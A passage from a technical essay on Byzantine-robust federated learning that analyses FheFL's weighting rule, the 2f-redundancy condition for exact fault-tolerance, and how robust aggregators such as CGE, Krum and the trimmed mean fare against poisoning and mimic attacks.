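But the argument has gaps even before it reaches the limit. The second step treats the model from a mixed run as the weighted average of two models from separate runs. This holds in special cases, such as the one-parameter example with equal curvature. But with $\alpha=0.2$ and a malicious curvature of 4, the mixed run ended at 0.5, while the weighted average is 0.2. The clients in a mixed run compute their gradients at the same shared model, so each group's path depends on what the other group sends.

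The fifth step also gives a model that is only parallel to $g_b$. With $\alpha=0.2$, every parameter would be 20% too small, and a one-parameter regression model would predict 4 wherever the benign-only model predicts 5 (own arithmetic). FheFL's weights sum to one, so if the malicious weight vanished, the benign clients would hold all the weight and the factor $1-\alpha$ would disappear. The claim therefore depends on whether the malicious weight vanishes.

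### The floor under the malicious weight

It cannot vanish if two or more attackers take part (own arithmetic). Add up the weights of the $f$ malicious clients in a round, and let $s$ be the benign clients' share of $D$, so that the malicious clients' share is $1-s$. The total malicious weight is

$$\alpha=\frac{f-(1-s)}{n-1}\;\ge\;\frac{f-1}{n-1}.$$

The attackers' combined weight is $f/(n-1)$ when their gradients have zero length. Because the clients' shares of $D$ sum to one, longer gradients can reduce that weight by at most $1/(n-1)$. With two attackers among ten clients, their weight lies between 0.111 and 0.222. With 20 among 100, it lies between 0.192 and 0.202, so the rule barely changes the 0.2 they would have under plain averaging. The rule weakens as more clients take part in a round, because a typical client's share of $D$ shrinks along with $1/n$.

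The argument in step 4 doesn't account for this floor. A longer malicious gradient does get a lower weight, but a weight can fall in every round without tending to zero. The previous section's condition for exact recovery by fading weights is that the malicious share goes to zero, so FheFL can't meet it with two attackers in each round.

The same calculation shows what a majority of weight means in this scheme. The benign clients' total weight is $(h-s)/(n-1)$. It exceeds the malicious total exactly when

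$$h-s>f-1+s,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h-f>2s-1.$$

The right-hand side always lies between $-1$ and 1, and $h-f$ is a whole number. If benign clients outnumber malicious ones, they have more weight, unless they lead by a single client and all malicious gradients are zero, in which case the weights are equal. If malicious clients outnumber benign ones, the benign clients never have more weight. If the numbers are equal, the group with the smaller sum of squared gradient lengths has more weight. Apart from ties, a benign majority of the weight in FheFL is therefore just a benign majority of the clients (own arithmetic), and the gradient lengths affect only the size of that majority.

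### Corollary 4 and the strength of the attack

Corollary 4 reaches a different condition for the same inequality. It rests on an assumption about gradient lengths: the expected squared length is at most $K^2$ for a benign client and at most $K^2+Z^2$ for a malicious one. (The paper writes $G^2$ for $K^2$, but $G$ stands for heterogeneity here.) The quantity $Z^2$ measures how much longer the malicious gradients may be. If every client's squared gradient length equals its upper limit, then $D=nK^2+fZ^2$, and the benign clients have more weight than the malicious ones when

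$$(h-f)(n-1)K^2+f(h-f+1)Z^2>0.$$

Both terms are positive or zero whenever $h>f$, so the inequality holds for every $Z$ (own arithmetic). The paper loses a minus sign on the way and arrives at a limit on the strength of the attack, which for $h>f$ is

$$Z^2<\frac{(h-f)(n-1)}{f(h-f+1)}K^2.$$

With 80 benign and 20 malicious clients, the right-hand side is $4.87K^2$. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report a limit of $10K^2$ for this case and conclude that the scheme can tolerate malicious gradients with up to 11 times the squared length allowed for benign ones. Their formula gives a value near 10 only when about 10 of 100 clients are malicious (own arithmetic).

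The inequality needs no limit on $Z$, so the discrepancy does not affect which group has more weight. More seriously, the corollary compares two upper bounds instead of the gradients that clients send. Malicious gradients can be shorter than benign ones, especially early in training if the model starts near the attacker's goal. The head-count calculation also covers these cases because it requires no assumption about gradient lengths.

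A longer malicious gradient lowers the sender's weight, which Corollary 4 concerns, but it also lengthens the vector that the server multiplies by that weight. The push on the model is the product of the weight and the vector, so the weight alone is a poor measure of it.

### Attackers against identical benign clients

To see where training ends, let every benign client have the loss $\frac12w^2$ and every attacker the loss $\frac12(w-1)^2$. These are the losses from the first example in the previous section, with equal curvature. The benign-only solution is 0 and the attackers' goal is 1. A benign gradient is $w$ and a malicious gradient is $w-1$, so

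$$D=hw^2+f(1-w)^2.$$

All the results below are own arithmetic and assume a learning rate small enough for training to settle.

Take first one benign client against one attacker. The benign client's weight is $(1-w)^2/D$, the attacker's is $w^2/D$, and the server's weighted average gradient is

$$\frac{w(1-w)(1-2w)}{D}.$$

This is positive between 0 and 0.5, so the parameter falls to 0 from any start in that range. It is negative between 0.5 and 1, so the parameter rises to 1 from any start there. At exactly 0.5 the two clients balance, but any small disturbance moves the parameter toward 0 or 1. Plain averaging would end at 0.5 from any start. Under FheFL's rule the result depends on the starting point, because the client whose goal is closer to the current model sends the shorter gradient and gets more weight.

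Two or more benign clients against one attacker behave as Corollary 3 claims. With $h$ benign clients the attacker's weight is $w^2/D$, and the average gradient simplifies to

$$\frac{w\,\bigl((h+1)w^2-3w+1\bigr)}{D}.$$

For $h\ge2$ the expression in the large brackets is always positive, so the parameter moves towards 0 from any starting point. With nine benign clients, the attacker's weight is about 0.011 when the parameter is at 0.1 and about 0.0001 when it reaches 0.01. Eventually only the attacker still sends a non-negligible gradient, so it accounts for almost all of $D$ and its weight approaches 0.

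With a second attacker this mechanism breaks down. If the model ever reached the benign-only solution, all benign gradients would be zero and the two attackers would split $D$ equally. Each would have a weight of $\frac{1}{2(n-1)}$, and their combined push would move the model away again. In the example with eight benign clients and two attackers, training comes to rest where the average gradient is zero, which leads to the equation

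$$90w^3-54w^2+22w-2=0.$$

Its only real solution is about 0.119. In this example, the resting point also equals the total malicious weight, so the benign clients hold about 0.88 of the weight and still do not recover their solution.

| Benign clients | Attackers | Final parameter, FheFL weights | Final parameter, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the start | 0.5 |
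| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.194 | 0.2 |

The example has an error floor of 0.119, even though its conditions are about as favourable to the claim as possible. The losses are strongly convex, the benign clients agree completely and the malicious clients only poison their data. The assumption behind Corollary 4 also holds with $K=1$ and $Z=0$, because no client's gradient ever has a squared length above 1 if training starts at 1.

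FheFL's rule does reduce the error. The remaining shift is about 40% smaller than under plain averaging when ten clients take part in a round, but only 3% smaller when all 100 do.

An earlier rule from the same group would have recovered the solution in this example. *Recursive Euclidean Distance Based Robust Aggregation Technique For Federated Learning* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and Liu, 2023), the short paper that preceded FheFL, makes each client's weight inversely proportional to its distance from the previous global model. In the example, this weight cancels the length of the client's gradient, so every client's contribution is the same size. The eight benign contributions outweigh the two malicious ones until the parameter reaches 0, and the malicious weight falls to zero along the way (own arithmetic). However, dividing by an encrypted distance is hard. FheFL's newer rule avoids this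 by dividing only by the decrypted total $D$, but it loses the property that Corollary 3 needs.

### Honest clients that disagree

Even a lone attacker can cause an error when the benign clients have different data. At the benign-only solution, their gradients cancel but are not individually zero. The benign clients therefore keep a share of $D$, which leaves the attacker with some weight. The rule also changes the balance among the benign clients, because those further from their own optimum get less weight.

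Suppose two benign clients have the loss $\frac12(w+1)^2$ and two others have $\frac12(w-1)^2$. Without an attacker, training ends at 0 under both FheFL's rule and plain averaging. Then add one attacker with the same loss as the second pair. Its update doesn't look unusual, because two honest clients send exactly the same vector. Plain averaging now ends at 0.2, while FheFL's rule ends at about 0.386, even though the benign clients hold 77% of the weight (own arithmetic).

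The rule makes the attack almost twice as effective in this case. The attacker gives the second group a small lead, and the model moves slightly towards that group. This leaves the first two clients further from the model, which makes their gradients longer and their weights lower, so the model moves further still. When the model converges, each of these two honest clients has a weight of about 0.153, compared with 0.231 for the attacker.

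The effect can appear without any attacker. The previous sections used two benign clients with the losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-5)^2$, whose equally weighted sum is smallest at 3. If these two are the only clients in an FheFL run, training ends at 1 from any start between 1 and 3, and at 5 from any start between 3 and 5 (own arithmetic). In each case, one client gets all the weight. "The benign-only solution" therefore depends on where the run begins.

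The pull is weaker with more clients, as the floor calculation suggests, but it always works against clients whose data differ from what the model has already learned. The paper's decision not to remove such clients outright helps them, but Corollary 3 does not account for the shift that lower weights cause.

### Two attackers with long updates

FheFL handles a single attacker well even if the attacker can send any vector. Suppose that the benign gradients have squared lengths that sum to $Q$ and that the attacker sends a vector of length $V$. After weighting, the length of its contribution is

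$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{QV}{Q+V^2}.$$

This is largest at $V=\sqrt Q$, where it equals $\frac{\sqrt Q}{2(n-1)}$. Beyond that point, a longer vector does less damage. If nine honest clients send a gradient of 1, the tenth can change the average by at most 0.167 through its own contribution (own arithmetic), whereas under plain averaging it can control the result completely.

Two colluders can escape this limit by sending the same long vector. Each accounts for almost half of $D$, so each keeps a weight of about $\frac{1}{2(n-1)}$ no matter how long the vector is. Their joint contribution is about $V/(n-1)$, which has no upper limit. If eight benign clients each send a gradient of 1 and two attackers each send $-17$, the benign clients hold about 89% of the weight, but the server's average is about $-1.03$ and the model moves in the wrong direction (own arithmetic).

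Rahulamathavan and colleagues exclude arbitrary updates and consider only data poisoning. In some models, however, poisoned data are enough to produce the same effect. The weights depend only on the ratios between gradient lengths, so in the example with eight benign clients and two attackers, changing the attackers' goal from 1 to any other number scales the result by the same factor. If each attacker holds the single training example $x=1$, $y=1000$ in a least-squares regression, training ends at about 119 (own arithmetic). Attackers cannot do this by flipping labels in softmax regression, because the gradients stay bounded.

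Encryption makes such attacks harder to investigate because the server decrypts only the sum of all squared lengths. It could notice that the total is suspiciously large, but it couldn't tell which clients are responsible.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments test a milder attack. Rahulamathavan and colleagues divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, evenly among 100 clients. They trained a small neural network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. In each round the server picked ten clients at random, two of them malicious on average. The malicious clients swapped the labels of 1s and 7s in their training images and did not change the other labels.

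Without attackers, FheFL's rule reached 98.78% accuracy on MNIST, and FedAvg reached 98.68%. The table gives the results with attackers, taken from the earlier version of the paper. Attack success is how often, on average, the attackers caused the misclassification they wanted. Krum is a robust aggregator that relies on updates with many close neighbours.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, 5% malicious | Accuracy, 15% | Accuracy, 20% | Attack success, 20% |
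|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 94.55% | 92.56% | 84.54% | 89.21% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.31% | 94.64% | 87.21% | 60.76% |
| Median | 96.43% | 95.04% | 88.72% | 61.69% |
| Krum | 94.63% | 93.09% | 86.93% | 74.32% |
| FheFL | 98.24% | 97.76% | 97.32% | 0.78% |

These gains are large and do not depend on Corollary 3 being true. FheFL lost only about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy with 20% malicious clients, and the attack almost never succeeded.

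For the revision, Rahulamathavan and colleagues added CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10. With 20% malicious clients, FheFL's accuracy fell about 13 percentage points, from 97.86% without attackers to 84.59%, while FedAvg reached 80.15% under the same attack. The attack succeeded in 4.24% of cases against FheFL and 22.58% against FedAvg. The 80 benign clients alone would have had less data than the 100 clients in the attack-free run, which may explain part of FheFL's drop in accuracy.

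A label-flipping attack can shift a model's solution without lowering its accuracy. Suppose benign clients label images of 7 as 7, malicious clients label them as 1, and the malicious clients have a weight of 0.15. A flexible classifier then minimizes the usual training loss by assigning a probability of 0.85 to 7 and 0.15 to 1 (own arithmetic). The predicted digit is still 7, so the test accuracy does not change, but the probabilities, and therefore the parameters, differ from those of the benign-only model.

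The same calculation makes the FedAvg result puzzling. With a malicious weight of 0.2, the correct digit should still have a probability of 0.8, yet the attack succeeded 89% of the time. The success rate also rose abruptly, from 10.05% with 15% malicious clients. Random selection could explain some of this, since the number of attackers varies from round to round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, it draws at least two attackers in about 64% of rounds. It draws a majority of attackers in about one round in 250 (own arithmetic), which is too rare to account for the whole effect. FheFL's lead over FedAvg on MNIST may therefore partly reflect an unusually weak baseline.

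In a separate test of convergence, the researchers tracked the loss during training for different numbers of attackers. The loss fell steadily when the share of attackers was small, and training went poorly when half the clients were malicious. They took this as support for their proof, but the loss would also fall steadily if training were converging to a model other than the benign-only one, as it does in the example that ends at 0.119. A direct test of Corollary 3 would be to train a model with only the 80 benign clients and compare its parameters or predictions with those of the model trained with attackers present.

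The MNIST experiments with attackers also ran without encryption. FheFL encrypts with CKKS, which computes with approximate numbers and so lowers accuracy even without attackers. With 100 clients, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points under the more precise of two settings and by 6.5 under the other. Both drops are larger than the one 20% malicious clients caused on MNIST, so an encrypted run would probably miss the benign-only solution for this reason too.

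Rahulamathavan and colleagues defend their limit of 20% malicious clients by arguing that a larger share is improbable in practice, because an attacker would have to compromise a great many devices to control even a small percentage of the millions of phones that use Google's keyboard. Within that limit, the experiments support FheFL as a practical defence against label flipping when clients have similar data. Corollary 3 still fails within the limit, though, since two attackers among ten clients are exactly 20%. Three of the same researchers later worked on a two-server scheme. In *DSFL*, the paper on that scheme, Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) write that current federated learning protocols struggle to defend against Byzantine clients and to keep models useful when clients' data differ.

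## When exact recovery is possible: redundancy among benign clients

FheFL's rule missed the benign-only solution in the example with eight identical benign clients and two attackers, but a different rule would have found it. When benign clients' data overlap too little, no rule can guarantee finding it.

Researchers in distributed optimisation call this task exact fault-tolerance. The server knows that at most $f$ of its $n$ clients are malicious, but not which ones. It must output a minimiser of the benign clients' total loss, $\sum_{i\in H}F_i(w)$, whatever the malicious clients send. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) credits Su and Vaidya with posing the problem and showing that it has no general solution, even for models with one parameter. They also proved that, for one-parameter models, the server can achieve the weaker goal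 of minimising a weighted sum of the benign losses in which at least $h-f$ of the $h$ benign clients have a weight bounded away from zero. With 80 benign and 20 malicious clients, up to 20 benign clients may have almost no weight in that sum.

Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, identified the condition under which the original goal is achievable. They call it 2f-redundancy. It holds if, for every set $S$ of at least $n-2f$ benign clients,

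$$\arg\min_w\sum_{i\in S}F_i(w)=\arg\min_w\sum_{i\in H}F_i(w),$$

where $\arg\min$ stands for the set of all minimisers. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, any 60 of the 80 benign clients must lead to the same solutions as all 80. The definition makes sense only for $f<n/2$, so a benign majority is a precondition. For convex, differentiable losses, Gupta and Vaidya prove that 2f-redundancy is both necessary and sufficient for exact fault-tolerance.

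### Seven clients, two of them malicious

Suppose a regression model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and five benign clients each hold one example. The parameters $(1,2)$ generated all the correct answers, without noise. A client's loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer.

| Benign client | Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Answer | Parameters that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $(1,0)$ | 1 | $w_1=1$ |
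| 3 and 4 | $(0,1)$ | 2 | $w_2=2$ |
| 5 | $(1,1)$ | 3 | $w_1+w_2=3$ |

No single client can determine both parameters, because every parameter pair on a line fits its example. But any three of these clients have at least two different lines among them, and those lines cross only at $(1,2)$. With $n=7$ and $f=2$, $n-2f$ is three, so 2f-redundancy holds.

Two malicious clients cannot make another point fit as many clients as $(1,2)$ does. Any other point fits the data of at most two benign clients, so even if both malicious clients claim that it fits theirs too, it fits at most four. The point $(1,2)$ fits at least five, so the server can find it by looking for the one point that fits at least five clients (own arithmetic).

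Liu and Vaidya (2024), in *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy*, state the general condition that the clients must have a common minimiser, and any point that is not one must fail to minimise the losses of at least $2f+1$ clients. This count includes the malicious clients, using the losses they would have if honest. Up to $f$ of the $2f+1$ may be malicious and hide the misfit, which leaves at least $f+1$ honest clients whose data contradict the wrong point. At most $f$ clients, all malicious, can falsely contradict a common minimiser. Gupta and Vaidya point out the similarity to error-correcting codes, which can correct $f$ wrong symbols if and only if any two codewords differ in at least $2f+1$ places.

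### A client with unique data

Now let clients 1 to 4 hold the input $(1,0)$ with the answer 1, while client 5 holds $(0,1)$ with the answer 2. The benign-only solution is still $(1,2)$, and it fits every benign client perfectly. But the data from clients 1, 2 and 3 alone do not determine $w_2$, so redundancy fails.

The two malicious clients each claim to hold the input $(0,1)$ with the answer 7. The server has four clients whose data imply $w_1=1$, one whose data imply $w_2=2$ and two whose data imply $w_2=7$. It would receive the same messages if client 5 were the only malicious client and the other six were honest, and the correct output would then be $(1,7)$ instead of $(1,2)$. The server cannot output both, however much computing power it has (own arithmetic). To tell the two cases apart, it would need outside information, such as the clean dataset that FLTrust's server holds.

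### Why no algorithm can do without redundancy

Gupta and Vaidya generalise this argument in their proof of necessity. They assume that every client sends the server a complete description of its loss function, which is the most information the server could have.

The proof begins by showing that the clients need a common minimiser. Suppose all $n$ clients are honest in one run, while in another client $i$ is malicious but sends the same loss function $F_i$. The server gets the same messages in both runs, so it outputs the same $w$. Exact recovery requires this $w$ to minimise the total loss with $F_i$ in the first run and without $F_i$ in the second. Both sums of gradients are therefore zero at $w$, and so is their difference, $\nabla F_i(w)$. Because $F_i$ is convex, $w$ minimises it. The same reasoning applies to every client, so exact recovery is impossible for any group that includes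 the losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-5)^2$, which have different minimisers.

A common minimiser is not enough, as the example with unique data showed. The rest of the proof supposes that redundancy fails and derives a contradiction:

1. Some group $S$ of $n-2f$ benign clients has a shared minimiser $v$ that does not minimise the loss of every other benign client.
2. The $f$ malicious clients send loss functions whose only minimum is at $v$.
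3. Since $v$ does not minimise the total benign loss, the server must not output it.
4. The same messages could also come from a system in which those $f$ senders are honest and the $f$ benign clients outside $S$ are the malicious ones. There, $v$ is the only correct output.

A server could still output the right answer by luck, but the theorem rules out a guarantee because no deterministic algorithm can be right in both situations.

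### Comparing subsets

Gupta and Vaidya prove that redundancy is sufficient by giving an algorithm in which the server searches for a point $w$ and a group $A$ of $n-f$ clients such that $w$ minimises the total reported loss of every subgroup of $n-2f$ clients in $A$. The search always succeeds, because any $n-f$ benign clients form such a group. The result is correct even if $A$ contains malicious clients. At most $f$ of its members are malicious, so at least one subgroup is entirely benign. By redundancy, any point that minimises that subgroup's total loss also minimises the total loss of all benign clients. This half of the theorem does not require the losses to be convex or differentiable.

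With seven clients there are 21 groups of five, each with ten subgroups of three. With 100 clients and $f=20$ there are about $5\times10^{20}$ groups, each with about $3.5\times10^{18}$ subgroups (own arithmetic).

Gupta and Vaidya also describe a simpler algorithm for losses that are never negative. The server shifts every reported loss so that its minimum is zero, then finds the group of $n-f$ clients with the lowest achievable total loss and outputs a minimiser for that group. The server no longer has to check subgroups, but the number of groups is still huge. The algorithm recovers the solution exactly if redundancy holds. Otherwise it guarantees only that some $h-f$ of the $h$ benign clients have a total loss at the output no higher than the lowest achievable total loss of all $h$. In the example with unique data, the wrong answer $(1,7)$ satisfies this guarantee because it fits clients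 1 to 4 perfectly, and the guarantee allows the server to ignore client 5, the only client with data about $w_2$.

### Noise and approximate redundancy

Exact redundancy does not hold under noise. In the first example with seven clients, suppose a measurement error changes client 1's answer from 1 to 1.1. Then no point fits all five benign clients. The benign-only solution moves to about $(1.04, 1.99)$, but clients 1, 3 and 4 alone would give $(1.1,2)$, and clients 2, 3 and 4 would give $(1,2)$ (own arithmetic).

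*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) therefore relaxes the condition. Clients satisfy $(2f,\varepsilon)$-redundancy if, for every group of $n-f$ clients and every subgroup of at least $n-2f$ of them, the two sets of minimisers are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives 2f-redundancy. In the noisy example, the solution for the five benign clients differs from the solutions for their subgroups by at most about 0.064 (own arithmetic).

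The paper proves that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ only if $(2f,\varepsilon)$-redundancy holds. Conversely, if it holds, a version of subset comparison guarantees an error of at most $2\varepsilon$. For each group of $n-f$ clients, the server computes a minimiser and measures its distance from the minimisers of each subgroup of $n-2f$. It then outputs the minimiser of the group whose largest such distance is smallest. This distance is at most $\varepsilon$, because redundancy ensures that a group of $n-f$ benign clients meets that bound. The chosen group also contains a subgroup of $n-2f$ benign clients, which has a minimiser within $\varepsilon$ of both the output and the benign-only solution, so the error is at most $2\varepsilon$. In the noisy example, the guaranteed error is about 0.13.

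Liu and colleagues measure error as a distance between parameters rather than a gap in loss, because multiplying every loss by ten makes the loss gap ten times larger without moving the minimisers.

### Filtering gradients by length

Subset comparison requires every client to reveal its whole loss function, which in federated learning would practically mean handing over its data. Practical algorithms use gradients instead. Each round, comparative gradient elimination (CGE) sorts the $n$ gradients by length, drops the $f$ longest, and adds up the rest. Gupta and Vaidya describe a variant that shortens the $f$ longest gradients to the length of the next longest instead of dropping them.

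Like FheFL, CGE uses only the lengths of gradients, but with eight identical benign clients and two attackers it ends at 0, whereas FheFL's rule ended at 0.119. When the parameter is below 0.5, the attackers' gradients are the longest, so the server drops them. Above 0.5, the server keeps them, but the remaining benign gradients outweigh them and bring the parameter down (own arithmetic). However, CGE's server has to see the individual lengths to sort them, and FheFL's encryption hides those lengths.

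CGE works in general if redundancy holds and the malicious clients are few enough. Let $d$ be the distance between the current model and the benign-only solution $w_H$. Assume that every benign loss is $L$-smooth, the average benign loss is $\mu$-strongly convex, and exactly $f$ clients are malicious.

- Under redundancy, every benign gradient is zero at $w_H$, so at distance $d$ none is longer than $Ld$.
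- If the server keeps a malicious gradient, it must have dropped a benign one that was at least as long. A malicious gradient that survives is therefore no longer than $Ld$ either.
- Together, the benign gradients pull the model towards $w_H$ with a strength of at least $(n-f)\mu d$. Dropping up to $f$ of them weakens the pull by at most $fLd$, and up to $f$ malicious ones can counteract it by another $fLd$.

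The model still moves towards $w_H$ if $(n-f)\mu>2fL$, that is, if

$$\frac{f}{n-f}<\frac{\mu}{2L}.$$

This is equivalent to the condition Liu and colleagues prove for CGE. Since $\mu$ cannot exceed $L$, the condition can hold only when fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. The malicious weight need not decrease during training, because the filter forces the malicious gradients to shrink along with the benign ones.

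Training can fail when the extra condition does not hold. In the noiseless example with seven clients, $\mu=0.4$ and $L=2$, so $f/(n-f)$ would have to be below 0.1, but it is 0.4. Suppose training has reached $(2,2)$. Clients 1 and 2 each send $(1,0)$, clients 3 and 4 send zero, and client 5 sends $(1,1)$. If both malicious clients send $(-0.9,0)$, the server drops the gradient from client 5 and the gradient from either client 1 or client 2. The remaining gradients add up to $(-0.8,0)$, which moves the model away from $(1,2)$. The malicious clients can repeat this in every round with longer vectors (own arithmetic). Subset comparison would find the solution from the same clients' loss functions.

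If only $(2f,\varepsilon)$-redundancy holds, Liu and colleagues bound CGE's final error by

$$\frac{4Lf}{a\mu}\,\varepsilon,\qquad a=1-\frac fn\left(1+\frac{2L}{\mu}\right).$$

This bound can be far weaker than the $2\varepsilon$ from subset comparison. With 10 malicious clients out of 100 and $L=2\mu$, it is $160\varepsilon$ (my calculation).

For the trimmed mean, their analysis instead requires the difference between any two benign gradients to be at most $\lambda$ times the length of the longer one, with $\lambda<\mu/(L\sqrt d)$, where $d$ now stands for the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, $\lambda$ must be below 0.001 even in the best case, $\mu=L$ (own arithmetic).

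These bounds can be very pessimistic. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues ran a regression with two parameters and noisy data on six clients, one of them malicious. The data satisfied $(2f,\varepsilon)$-redundancy with $\varepsilon=0.089$. When the malicious client reversed its gradient, CGE ended 0.024 from the benign-only solution and the trimmed mean 0.017. When it sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200, the errors were only 0.00005 and 0.0015, presumably because such long vectors are easy to filter out. The values of $\mu$ and $L$ in this experiment give $a\approx-0.10$, so the theorem for CGE did not apply. The noise moved the benign-only solution 0.08 from the true parameters, further than either attack moved the model from the benign-only solution (own arithmetic).

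### Local steps and networks without a server

Redundancy also prevents the shift in the solution that benign clients can cause by taking several local steps per round. At a common minimiser, every benign gradient is zero, so each benign client returns the model unchanged however many steps it takes. For the same reason, the relative weights of the benign clients do not affect the solution, as long as all are positive.

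Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2021), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy*, adapt the filter to this setting. In their method, called comparative elimination, the server drops the $f$ client models furthest from the current shared model and averages the rest. With one local step, it differs from CGE only in the size of the server's step. They prove exact recovery under redundancy for any number of local steps if $f/(n-f)\le\mu/(3L)$ and the learning rate is small enough.

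That result assumes that clients compute exact gradients. If they estimate gradients from random samples of their data, with variance $\sigma^2$, the bound on the expected squared error contains a term of order $\sigma^2f/(n-f)$ that a smaller learning rate does not remove. The benign clients' estimates are no longer zero at $w_H$, so the filter also lets through malicious vectors of similar length. Larger samples reduce the variance and therefore this error term.

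Gupta and colleagues tested comparative elimination on 50 clients that estimated a vector of ten numbers, where the malicious clients' data came from a vector twice as large. With 8 to 24 malicious clients, the filter had a smaller error than the trimmed mean, the median and a variant of Krum. By my calculation, the theorem covers at most 12 malicious clients in this setting. The attack was mild because the malicious clients did not adapt their data to the filter.

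In a network without a server, a malicious client can also tell different clients different things. If every client can communicate with every other and $f<n/3$, the clients can use a known broadcast protocol to simulate a server. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, give a more direct method. Each client starts from a minimiser of its own loss and sends it to the others. In every round it ignores the $f$ estimates furthest from its own, moves towards the rest and then goes to the nearest minimiser of its own loss. If redundancy holds, all benign clients converge to the benign-only solution provided that

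$$\frac{f}{n-f}<\left(1-\sqrt{1+\frac{\mu}{L}}\right)^2.$$

The table shows the largest number of malicious clients among 100 for which each theorem guarantees exact recovery, assuming redundancy (own arithmetic).

| $\mu/L$ | Subset comparison | CGE | Comparative elimination, local steps | Comparative elimination, no server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 33 | 25 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 19 | 14 | 4 |
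| 0.1 | 49 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If some clients cannot communicate directly, the connections between clients matter too. Liu and Vaidya study a closely related problem in which each client knows its own set of minimisers and all benign clients must find the points their sets have in common. They derive a necessary condition for algorithms in which a client stores only its current set. If any $f$ or fewer clients are removed and the rest are divided in any way into two parts, one of which has at least $f+1$ clients, then some client in the other part must receive messages from at least $f+1$ of them. With fewer connections, a client could not tell whether all the clients that reject a point are lying.

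### How plausible redundancy is

Researchers from the same group disagree about how realistic the redundancy condition is. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya write in their paper on local steps that the condition looks contrived but arises naturally in many applications, including distributed learning. Liu and colleagues call exact fault-tolerance extremely difficult, if not impossible, in practical distributed learning, because clients' data usually come from different distributions.

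Both papers agree that redundancy holds when all clients' data come from the same distribution, but this refers to the expected loss over the whole distribution, and a client has only a finite sample. Suppose 80 benign clients each estimate an average from 100 observations that have a standard deviation of 1. The clients' averages then have a standard deviation of 0.1. With $f=20$, the 60 benign clients with the lowest averages would give an estimate about 0.04 below that of all 80. So $\varepsilon$ is about 0.04 even though the distributions are identical, and halving it takes four times as much data (own arithmetic). If a model has enough parameters to fit every benign example, the clients have a common minimiser even with finite samples, but as the example with unique data showed, that does not guarantee redundancy.

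Engineers can sometimes create redundancy, for instance by pointing several sensors at the same object or giving several machines in a data centre the same examples. A federated server cannot create redundancy this way because the data stay with the clients.

Rare data pose a more basic problem. With 100 clients and $f=20$, at least 21 benign clients must hold each piece of information that affects the solution, because any 60 of the 80 benign clients must be enough to determine the solution without the other 20. The server can lower this number only by assuming fewer attackers. With $f=10$, 11 benign clients are enough. Suppose 15 phones hold text in a regional dialect, and this text changes the best model. A server that allows for 20 attackers cannot distinguish these phones from 15 malicious clients with invented text (own arithmetic).

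## Robust aggregation and the error that remains when clients differ

A server that cannot rely on redundancy can still limit how far attackers move the model, usually by replacing the weighted average with a robust aggregator. Some error generally remains, and its size depends on the aggregator, the share of attackers and how much the benign clients differ.

### Combining the updates

Four common rules each reduce the clients' $n$ vectors to one:

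- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter's gradient separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum picks one client's vector, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

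All four rules count each client once, regardless of its aggregation weight. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) adds a step called nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies one of the rules to these averages.

Suppose four benign clients send one-parameter gradients of 0, 2, 5 and 9, which average 4, and one attacker sends 24.

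| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5 |
| Geometric median | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.33 |
| Krum | 2 |
| Mixing, then any of the four robust rules | 4 |

With mixing, the robust rules recover the benign average exactly here because the four nearest vectors to each benign vector are the benign vectors themselves. Without mixing, every robust rule misses that average, even though the attacker is an obvious outlier. The median and Krum depend on there being a typical client, and no single client is typical when the benign clients disagree.

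This weakness appears even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 honest clients. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the researchers divided the images among the clients by digit. Accuracy was 98.75% with plain averaging, 89.90% with Krum, 82.60% with the geometric median and 80.36% with the coordinate-wise median. The classifiers trained with the three robust rules had mostly learned the two or three most common digits. When the researchers divided the images randomly instead, all three rules reached at least 97.7%.

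An attacker can exploit the same weakness by copying an honest client. The server cannot filter out the copies without also filtering out the original. In a test of this mimic attack with 5 attackers among 25 clients holding different digits, plain averaging reached 92.73% accuracy, the geometric median 78.93%, the coordinate-wise median 64.27% and Krum 37.33%.

In this example of the attack, eight benign clients have the loss $(w-1)^2$ from earlier sections and eight have $(w-5)^2$, so the benign-only solution is 3. Four attackers copy the second group. Training then ends at the following values (own arithmetic).

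| Rule | Final parameter | Final parameter with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.4 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5 | 4 |
| Krum | 5 | 4 |

With the copies, the second group has 12 of the 20 vectors, so the median follows that group completely. Mixing halves this error because it replaces each vector from the second group with an average of 12 vectors from that group and 4 from the other, which pulls it towards the middle.

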